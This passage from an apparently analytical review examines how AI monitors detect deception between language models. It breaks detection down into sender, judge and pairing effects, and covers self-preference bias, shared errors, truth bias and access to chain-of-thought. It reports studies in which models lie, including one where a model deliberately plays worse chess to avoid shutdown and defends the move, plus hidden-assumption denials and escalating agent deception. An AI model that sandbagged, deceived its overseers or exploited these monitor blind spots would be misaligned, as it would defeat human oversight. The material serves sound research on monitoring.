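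Models' ratings as crewmates correlated strongly with their skill at detection (r = 0.81), but their ratings as impostors correlated only weakly with their skill at deception (r = 0.22) and more with how well they survived as impostors (r = 0.47). Two other rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, showed the same pattern. With only 20 models, the true correlation between impostor ratings and deception could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate link is possible, but it is still clearly weaker than the link between crewmate ratings and detection.

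Mirakhor found that larger open models were better at detection but not at deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded the reverse from win-based ratings. The two studies used different models and versions of the game, so neither refutes the other. But win-based ratings are a poor measure of how well impostors deceive, so they are poor evidence that deception is improving faster than detection.

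Impostors were also less successful against other models than against copies of themselves. For a single model, this could mean that its opponents were better at spotting impostors than it was. When results are averaged over a full set of models, differences in general ability cancel out, so a consistent drop points to a self-pairing effect.

None of these tournaments combines verdicts on individual statements with an independent record of which statements were false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) supplies such a record. Seven models played games in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's sandbox, and another model labeled each public statement true or false after seeing what the speaker knew. The dataset keeps only statements that received the same label twice. Because crewmates rarely lie, the researchers also had models replay crewmates' turns with instructions to assert a particular falsehood, which added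 1,616 lies. This makes it possible to distinguish lying from being an impostor.

If several judge models labelled these roughly 6,500 statements, the results would form a crossed design with stored messages. They would not cover statements that mislead without a false claim, because the dataset leaves these out, and Milkowski and Weninger found that impostors deceived mainly by being vague.

### Which effects each test identifies

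Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that applies the social relations model to deception between AI models. They did find papers on its statistics and papers on deception tests, some with suitable data. For example, Heitkoetter and colleagues crossed four AI models as deceivers and detectors in 2024, and Costa and Vicente published enough of their Mini-Mafia results for a partial decomposition. In the table, "for winning" marks effects on who won the game, which may depend on more than deception and detection.

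| Test | Who met whom | Sender effect | Judge effect | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvo | Three models, each against copies of itself | No | No | No |
| Milkowski and Weninger | One model against copies of itself | No | No | No |
| *WOLF* | Unnamed models, compared by role | No | No | No |
| Kao and colleagues | GPT-4o and people, read by one detector | Only for that detector, and mixed with the innocent players' skill | No | No |
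| Google | Several models, with one published rating each | No | No | No |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | 18 models, mixed at random in each game | Yes, for winning | Yes, for winning, but diluted | Not estimated |
| Foaster.ai | Seven models, every pair in both roles | Yes, for winning | Yes, for winning | Mixed with chance |
| Mirakhor | 21 models, against copies and other models | Yes | Yes | Self-pairing only |
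| Heitkoetter and colleagues | Four models, all 16 combinations | Yes, mixed with willingness | Yes, mixed with credulity | Not estimated |
| Costa and Vicente | Ten models in each role, against five backgrounds | Yes, for winning | Yes, for winning | Yes, with backgrounds |

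## Pairing effects between AI models

The clearest pairing effect among people came from friends judging friends, but most pairs in a lie-detection study are strangers. AI models are often more closely connected. A model can judge a copy of itself. Two models may come from the same developer and share training data, and developers sometimes train one model on text that another wrote. These links could make pairing effects larger among models than among human strangers. The effects could also be more predictable, because testers know about many of the links in advance.

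Most of the evidence on pairing effects comes from studies of grading, in which a model rates answers or picks the better of two, and no model is trying to deceive another. A judge that overrates familiar writing might too often believe lies written in a familiar style. But it might also believe true statements in that style more often, which would make it more credulous with a sender who writes that way but no worse at telling that sender's lies from its truths. The experiments on deception mostly recorded who won a game.

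### When a model judges its own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study of self-preference, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 two summaries of the same news article. They asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. All three models favoured their own summaries, which a difference in quality can't explain, because if GPT-4's summaries were better than Llama 2's, Llama 2 would have preferred them too. Training that made a model better at recognising its own writing also strengthened its preference for it, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference.

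Later results are less uniform. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues had nine models grade more than 5,000 answers that people had also graded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than the human grades justified, two other Claude models barely did so, and Llama 3 8B gave its own lower marks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer merely because the question is too hard for it, and proposes checking whether it also picks similarly wrong answers from a model of comparable ability.

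Knowing who wrote a text can affect an AI judge's score more than the text itself does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no right answer and found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

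Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*) ran the experiment closest to monitoring. They asked models to write fixes for software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct. When a model rated its own fixes in a fresh conversation, it ranked a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated the fix in the same reply, and to 92% when it did so one turn later. For fixes written by another model, the figure stayed at 99% in both formats. Explicitly telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. In one test on insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a dangerous change when they judged it as part of their own earlier work.

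A round-robin with stored statements would miss this effect, because each judge reads every statement in a fresh conversation. Testers who want a model to check its own work mid-task should test it in that setting. The experiment covers bugs and security risks, though, not lies. The evidence on deception is mixed. Mirakhor's impostors did better against copies of themselves than against other models, but the same-model games in Mini-Mafia showed no clear effect.

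To estimate a self-pairing effect, testers can add a variable to the logistic model for individual verdicts. It equals 1 when the sender and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise:

β × self + x × β′ × self

As before, x is ½ for a truth and −½ for a lie. A positive β means models believe their own statements more readily than predicted from their sender and judge effects. A negative β′ means they are worse than predicted at distinguishing their own lies from their own truths. The grading studies mainly provide evidence about β, but a monitor's accuracy also depends on β′.

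### Models from the same family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran a fully crossed test of preference with four families of open models. A judge from each family compared answers from every two families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers. Each family won more comparisons with its own judge than with the other three:

| Family that wrote the answers | Comparisons won with its own family's judge (%) | Won with the other judges (%) | Lift (points) |
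|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

The table compares the marks that different judges give the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's marks for its own family with its marks for the others would mix bias with the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen's judge looks strongly biased (16 points) and Yi's not at all, although both families have a lift of 7.6 points. They look different because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Similarly, in a deception test, a judge that believes its own family's lies more than other lies may have no special weakness for them, because every judge may find that family convincing.

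A quarter of the 16 combinations are same-family, so the average lift of 6.7 points alone gives pairing effects a modest standard deviation of √(¼ × ¾ × 6.7²), or 2.9 points. The lift still matters to an operator whose monitor and agent share a family.

Familiar wording may explain part of the same-family effect. Same-family answers were about twice as predictable to the judges, token by token, as answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the effect shrank by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both predictable and good.

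Models' training history may matter more than who developed them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on text written by the judge itself or a related model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge had written the text, 19.3% when the judge was descended from the writer or vice versa, 8.9% when the two came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family.

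The family term has the same form as the self term. Spiliopoulou and colleagues set the family variable to 0 for self-pairings to avoid counting the same favouritism twice. Training on another model's outputs needs two variables, one for a judge that learned from the sender and one for a sender that learned from the judge, because the effects may differ. Koster and colleagues included a similar variable in their study of advice at work and found that employees were more likely to ask for advice from someone with the same boss. With many verdicts per pair, testers can fit the statistical model with and without the family variable to see how much including it reduces the pairing variance.

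### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different developers can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy made a bigger difference, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors. Recording which family each model belongs to would not capture every similarity. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

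Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity directly:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. In a simple version that counts only right and wrong, two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

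Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

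These judges were marking honest mistakes, and similarity may affect lie detection differently. A judge that shares a sender's misconception will accept the mistake because it would have made the same one. But a liar knows the right answer, so a judge with the same knowledge probably knows it too. Similarity could therefore help a judge catch lies about general knowledge. It could make lies harder to catch when the sender invents facts, because details that seem plausible to the sender may also seem plausible to a similar judge. None of these grading studies tests either possibility.

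The similarity term uses the similarity score where the family term uses a 0 or 1. Testers should calculate the score from questions outside the deception test, since otherwise the same verdicts would help predict themselves. Models from the same family tend to make similar errors, so the family and similarity terms will be hard to separate in a test of eight models.

Greater similarity between models doesn't necessarily mean larger pairing effects. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If all models become equally similar to one another, similarity will no longer distinguish one pair from another. Errors that all judges share will appear as message effects. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items in a labelling task, where independent errors would have produced fewer than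 one such item. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

### When A fools B, B fools C and C fools A

Pairing effects can also form cycles. Suppose A fools B more often than B fools A, B fools C more often than C fools B, and C fools A more often than A fools C. Sender and judge effects alone can't produce this. Without pairing effects or noise, A fools B more often than B fools A whenever

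A's sender effect − A's judge effect > B's sender effect − B's judge effect

where a high judge effect means that a model believes more lies. Each model therefore has a single number, and the model with the higher number comes out ahead in every exchange. Three numbers can't each be higher than the next in a circle.

These results must be compared with those in the opposite direction (B fooling A, C fooling B and A fooling C). If judges believe 60% of lies on average, then A fooling B, B fooling C and C fooling A will each happen most of the time, even when all three models are identical.

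Sharing a developer or making similar mistakes can't create a cycle, because similarity is the same in both directions. A cycle requires something one-sided, such as a sender whose confident style works on one particular judge. Similarity therefore tends to make the pair covariance positive, while cycles make it negative.

Cycles are common by chance. With three identical models, each of the three exchanges is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A test of eight models contains 56 groups of three, so noise alone would produce about 14 cycles. Counting cycles is therefore a poor test for pairing effects, and their size is more informative. If the three leads in a cycle are 20, 15 and 18 percentage points, they total 53. Sender and judge effects cancel out of this total, leaving only pairing effects and noise. With 40 lies in each direction and about 60% of them believed,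 chance gives the total a standard deviation of 19 points. A total of 53 would be strong evidence of pairing effects if the testers had picked those three models in advance, but as the largest of 56 totals, it could arise by chance up to a quarter of the time.

### Checking whether a leftover is stable

Testers can correlate the leftovers from two full runs, as they would compare two halves of one test. With the earlier example's pairing variance of 25 and noise variance of 60, the expected correlation is 0.29. With eight models, the 56 leftovers contain only about 41 independent values, so a test with 40 lies per pair has roughly an even chance of detecting a correlation that small. Doubling the number of lies to 80 per pair halves the noise variance, which raises the expected correlation to 0.45 and the chance of detecting it to more than 80%.

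In Awuni and colleagues' checks, the average family effect was stable, but the effects for individual families varied. The average lift was 6.2 points on 62 held-out prompts and 6.6 with smaller judges running at higher numerical precision, both close to the overall 6.7. With the smaller judges, however, Gemma's lift rose from 8.4 to 11.5 points and Qwen's fell from 7.6 to 3.7, so a ranking of families by bias would not have been reliable.

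Shuffling within prompts tested whether the lift in these judgments could be due to chance, and gave p = 0.0002. Shuffling the family labels gave weaker evidence (p = 0.038). With four families there are just 24 ways to match judges with writers, so this kind of test can't give much stronger evidence, however many prompts it uses. Testers need more families to get evidence that shared families matter in general.

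### How much sender and judge effects explain

Two studies give good reason to think pairing effects are minor. Costa and Vicente's formula predicted Mini-Mafia results fairly well without a term for particular pairs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested models against one another in four games of deception or oversight, including Mafia and a game of hiding and finding flaws in code. It gave each model one Elo rating per role, and in several games these ratings rose fairly steadily with general ability. In Mafia, they rose faster for villagers than for the deceiver.

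Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found a similar pattern in a version of Among Us set in Minecraft. Each of 12 models played impostor against all 12 as crewmates, including copies of itself, over 1,152 games. Models that won more often as impostors also won more often as crewmates (r = 0.71), which suggests that general ability matters more than skill specific to either role. With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

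Neither study rules out important pairing effects between deceivers and detectors. An Elo rating treats any pairing effect as chance, so a good fit to the general trend doesn't show how far individual pairings depart from it. Ahn and colleagues ran only eight games per pairing, and even the 96 games between copies of the same model could miss a self-pairing effect of 10 points. Their games also seldom depended on catching liars. In a related set of 192 games, only seven of the crewmates' 105 wins came from voting out the impostors.

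Wide differences in general ability will also hide most pairing effects, and Engels and colleagues' study ranged from models as weak as Llama 3.2 3B to ones as strong as GPT-4o. An operator usually chooses among monitors of similar quality, where the general effects are small and a pairing effect can determine which monitor does better. On the Elo scale, Awuni and colleagues' same-family effect is about 47 points. The 14 models in Engels and colleagues' study span 274 points in general ability, but adjacent models are at most 46 points apart. If family affected belief in lies as much as it affected preference between answers, it could reverse the order of two closely ranked models, though it couldn't make the weakest model look like the strongest.

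## What weak judge differences in people predict for AI monitors

An operator who wants to catch more deception can replace the monitor, give it more evidence, move its threshold, or change which models it watches. Bond and DePaulo's finding that people hardly differ in accuracy suggests that replacing the monitor would help little. That seems true of AI models when a statement contains few clues to whether it is a lie, but not when a judge can use knowledge or reasoning to check the statement, because models differ widely in both. Credulity varies a good deal among people and seems to vary even more among AI judges.

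### What choosing the best of 20 monitors gains

Suppose a company tests 20 monitors on 100 statements each and picks the one that labels the most correctly. If the monitors are right a little over half the time, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 scores is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so even if all 20 monitors were equally good, the winner would typically score about 9 points above average.

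The share of the winner's lead that will remain on new statements is, on average,

real variance ÷ (real variance + noise variance)

With Bond and DePaulo's standard deviation of 0.8 points, that share is 0.64 ÷ 25.64, or 2.5%. With a standard deviation of 9 points, about the spread among the Mini-Mafia villagers, it is 76%. Here are the results for these and two values in between:

| Real standard deviation among monitors (points) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
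|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 19 | 15 |

A longer test would not help much in the first row, because even if the company measured all 20 monitors perfectly, the best would be only 1.5 points above average. If monitors are like human judges, the company should therefore choose the cheapest adequate one and work on evidence and thresholds. But 0.8 is probably too low even for people, so the row for 3 points is a fairer version of the prediction. In that row, the company gains 3 points but thinks it has gained 11.

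Researchers already choose judges from small tests like this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) needed a model to label transcripts as lies or truths, so they compared five candidates with a human annotator on 65 transcripts. They chose GPT-5, which agreed with the annotator on 53. GPT-4o agreed on 51, Claude Opus 4 on 48 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 44, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed much less often. The test was good enough to rule out GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5's lead of two transcripts over GPT-4o could easily reverse in another sample, because chance gives each count a standard deviation of about 3.5.

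### How far the comparison with people goes

Weak cues would make AI judges similar in accuracy for the same reason they make people similar. If an ideal judge could get only 56% of statements right, and no judge does worse than guessing, every judge's true accuracy lies between 50% and 56%. The standard deviation then can't exceed 3 points, however much the judges differ in intelligence. If an ideal judge could get 95% right, the standard deviation could be as high as 22 points. Models may also share biases, and the more capable ones tend to make the same mistakes, which would narrow the spread further.

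However, AI models vary far more in knowledge and reasoning than the people in these studies, many of whom were students. Greater knowledge would not have helped those people much, because many of the statements were about the senders' private feelings. But a monitor may have to judge claims about chemistry or computer code, which a model that knows the subject can check.

Bond and DePaulo acknowledged one limit that applies to monitors: experimenters had asked the judges to look for lies, so the studies could not show who becomes suspicious unprompted. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless asked to assess a statement's truth. This dependence on prompting matters little for a dedicated monitor, which always has that instruction, but more for a model that supervises another's work and has to notice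 problems unprompted.

The judges also had no outside evidence, so Bond and DePaulo's figures do not show whether people differ much more in how well they find and use evidence than in how well they read a stranger's manner. An operator can give a monitor evidence such as documents, records of the sender's actions or the reasoning the sender wrote before answering.

Finally, researchers paired judges with senders at random, but outside the laboratory people mostly judge friends, relatives and colleagues, whose habits they know. An operator can likewise choose which monitor watches which model and show the monitor examples of that model's earlier lies and truths.

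### AI judges on the same human statements

The closest match to the human experiments comes from Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*. They gave eight models the same task of labelling 200 hotel reviews written by people, half of them deceptive. Each model did this under three prompts. One asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, another mentioned that the text might be deceptive, and the last said that half the texts were. Six of the models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, and a non-reasoning model from the same developer. The table averages their results over the three prompts, with d' calculated from the published percentages:

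| Judge | Correct (%) | Called true (%) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 69.5 | 54.5 | 1.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 64.0 | 44.8 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8 | 66.8 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.2 | 90.8 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 78.7 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 0.12 |

Under any one prompt, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 8 points across the six judges, or 4 to 7 after removing variation due to chance. That is several times Bond and DePaulo's estimate for people. If the standard deviation among monitors were 6 points, the top scorer of the 20 in the company's test would have a true accuracy about 9 points above average, a worthwhile gain. But six models are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and it could plausibly be as low as about 3 points, which is not far from what people might show. An operator choosing among models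 of similar strength would probably also see a narrower spread than in this mix of stronger and weaker ones.

The share of reviews that judges called true varied much more, with a standard deviation of 16 to 22 points. The judges therefore differed more in credulity than in accuracy, as people do.

GPT-4.1 seems to be an able judge with a badly placed threshold. Its accuracy was 12 points lower than o3's, but it accepted 98% of truths and caught 16% of lies, which gives it about the same d'. If its threshold were halfway between the average lie and the average truth, its accuracy would be about 70%. This estimate is rough, because GPT-4.1 misjudged only 6 of 300 truths, and misjudging 12 would have lowered its d' to about 0.8. DeepSeek V3 has a nearly neutral threshold but can hardly tell lies from truths, so moving the threshold would not help.

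Barkett and colleagues interpret the pattern of accepting nearly all truths while missing most lies as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. But the prompts didn't include a user's opinion, so a low threshold for calling reviews true is a simpler explanation. They also found that reasoning models called fewer reviews true than non-reasoning models did (59% against 71%), although R1 called more reviews true than V3 under all three prompts. The reasoning models were about 7 points more accurate on average, but their average d' was only 0.77 against 0.58, so part of that lead came from better-placed thresholds.

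All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The reviews have been public since 2011, so some models may have seen them in training. Hotel reviews may also contain clearer clues to deception than most human lies do.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* supports this last point. It collected 39,200 judgments from four models on five collections of statements. Overall, the models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of statements true, both very close to the figures for people. On the hotel reviews, accuracy ranged from about 52% to 72%, depending on the theory of deception in the prompt. On the Miami University statements about liked and disliked people, accuracy stayed between 50% and 54% with most of the theories, and human viewers had scored 51%. When neither people nor models can do much better than guessing, the statements themselves are probably limiting accuracy.

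In that study, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3 did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they judged statements truthful, although each made 9,800 judgments, enough to detect a gap of about 2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three models and also judged statements truthful more often.

Giving the judges more to read did not by itself make them more accurate. In half of the trials, they received passages from the main publications on a theory in addition to a summary of its principles. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without. The passages were about lying in general and added nothing about the particular statement, so they don't count as better evidence here.

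### How truth bias changes with the model and the material

Early AI judges were more trusting than people. Markowitz and Hancock found that people called 59% to 64% of statements true, while three chatbots called 67% to 99% true. The 67% figure came from a prompt that said half the statements were lies. People were 50% to 53% accurate, and the chatbots were about as accurate when the prompt didn't give the share of lies.

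The same judge can be trusting with one kind of material and suspicious with another. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model labelled 72% of statements about friends as true, but it labelled more than three-quarters of students interviewed about possible cheating as liars. In one of the studies where the model was suspicious, it labelled 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths, according to MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site. These rates give a d' of about 0.2, close to the human average, so the model's high accuracy on lies came almost entirely from a bias toward answering "lie".

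The wording of the question can have a similar effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 67% of the hotel reviews true when the prompt was neutral and 29% when it mentioned deception. Operators should therefore set a monitor's threshold using the same wording and kind of statements that the monitor will see in use. A threshold chosen on statements about friends would be badly wrong for accusations of cheating.

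### Stronger models as judges

Tests on AI models' lies suggest that a stronger judge can help a great deal. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in settings that tempt a model to lie. In one, a model playing chess learned that its developers would shut it down if its rating rose above a limit, then picked a worse move and defended it. In another, a model played a media relations specialist whose manager wanted statements about a product recall to focus on a packaging defect instead of possible contamination.

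AUROC, the measure of detection used here, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The human average d' of 0.24 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. Without special training, small models scored near 0.5, Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99. Larger models usually did better.

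The models' scores ranged from chance to nearly perfect, but this does not clearly refute the prediction because the models mostly judged their own lies. As in the games with one model in every seat, this mixes sender and judge effects, and Qwen3-235B's lies may have been easier to spot. The labels are also uncertain because they came from GPT-5, which changed about a quarter of the original labels in its review, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-5.

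Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, provide evidence that the sender does matter. They instructed 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia, and tested four methods of detecting the lies. All four methods worked better on more capable models (rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71). Part of the improvement that Hopkins and colleagues found could therefore come from larger models' lies being easier to detect.

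Training a monitor to detect lies helped much less on types of lies it had not been trained on. When Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma models on half of the lie types, AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the same model without training. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with lies told in a role. The detectors seem to have learned features of particular settings. A company that compared monitors only on the lie types used in training would therefore overrate a trained one.

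### Access to the sender's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that can read it has evidence that no judge in the human experiments had. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One type of model assumes that the user is female and uses feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The assumption appears openly in the model's reasoning, so a judge who reads only the denial misses the clearest clue.

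On these models, a judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on truths and on lies) of 82%. Three other methods, which used the model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers, reached 50%, 52% and 65%. All three had done much better on lies that the researchers had simply instructed models to tell. *Did you lie?* acknowledges that the design favours the judge that reads the reasoning, because the researchers had used the reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. The four methods also differ in more than the evidence they use, so a cleaner test would give the same judge the same answers with and without the reasoning.

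How much such a judge could gain depends on how often the reasoning reveals what the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight models that had received misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer didn't mention it in 55.4% of cases, so a monitor that read only the answers would miss those acknowledgments. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced a model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, so even the most able judge could not find an admission.

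*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's reasoning isn't always revealing, even when the model needs it to do the task and the behaviour is harmless. Some failures happen because a model picks an answer first and then writes reasons for it. But this can't explain every failure, because two small models gave some of the hinted answers only when they reasoned.

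A record of what the sender said and did earlier is another kind of evidence. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent carried out 14 connected consulting tasks for an AI supervisor. Random events, such as the loss of survey data the agent needed, added pressure. At the end, a separate auditor model read the complete history and marked deceptive steps. Across 11 models, the histories contained sequences of escalating deception that tests of single replies cannot show. Having the same auditor label single replies and then full histories would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra evidence.

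### Deciding what to change

An operator can diagnose the problem by running a pilot in which several monitors label the same new statements from the models they will watch. Each monitor should give a suspicion score as well as a verdict.

| Result of the pilot | What to change |
|---|---|
| The monitor ranks lies above truths, but misses too many lies or raises too many false alarms | The threshold |
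| Every monitor ranks lies and truths little better than chance | The evidence |
| One monitor catches more lies than the others at the same false-alarm rate | The monitor |
| The monitor does well in general but badly with one sender | The pairing |

Operators should decide what evidence monitors will see before comparing them, because monitors that perform equally without a piece of evidence may perform very differently with it. Suppose a strong monitor and a weak one both score 55% when they read only the answers. With the sender's reasoning, the strong one might reach 85% and the weak one 65%. Operators who ran a pilot without the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the choice of monitor doesn't matter. If they can't get access to the reasoning and every monitor stays near 55%, the human result is a good guide and the cheapest monitor will do.

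When one monitor leads, the operator should shrink its estimated lead, as in the example of 20 monitors, before deciding whether it is large enough to justify switching. Retesting the top three or four on new statements takes much less work than a longer test of all 20, and shows whether the lead is real. The new statements should include kinds of lies that none of the monitors saw in training.

A monitor's apparent weakness with one sender needs a retest too. If other monitors catch that sender's lies, the operator can assign one of them to that sender instead. If they all fail, the problem is the sender or the evidence, and changing the pairing won't help.
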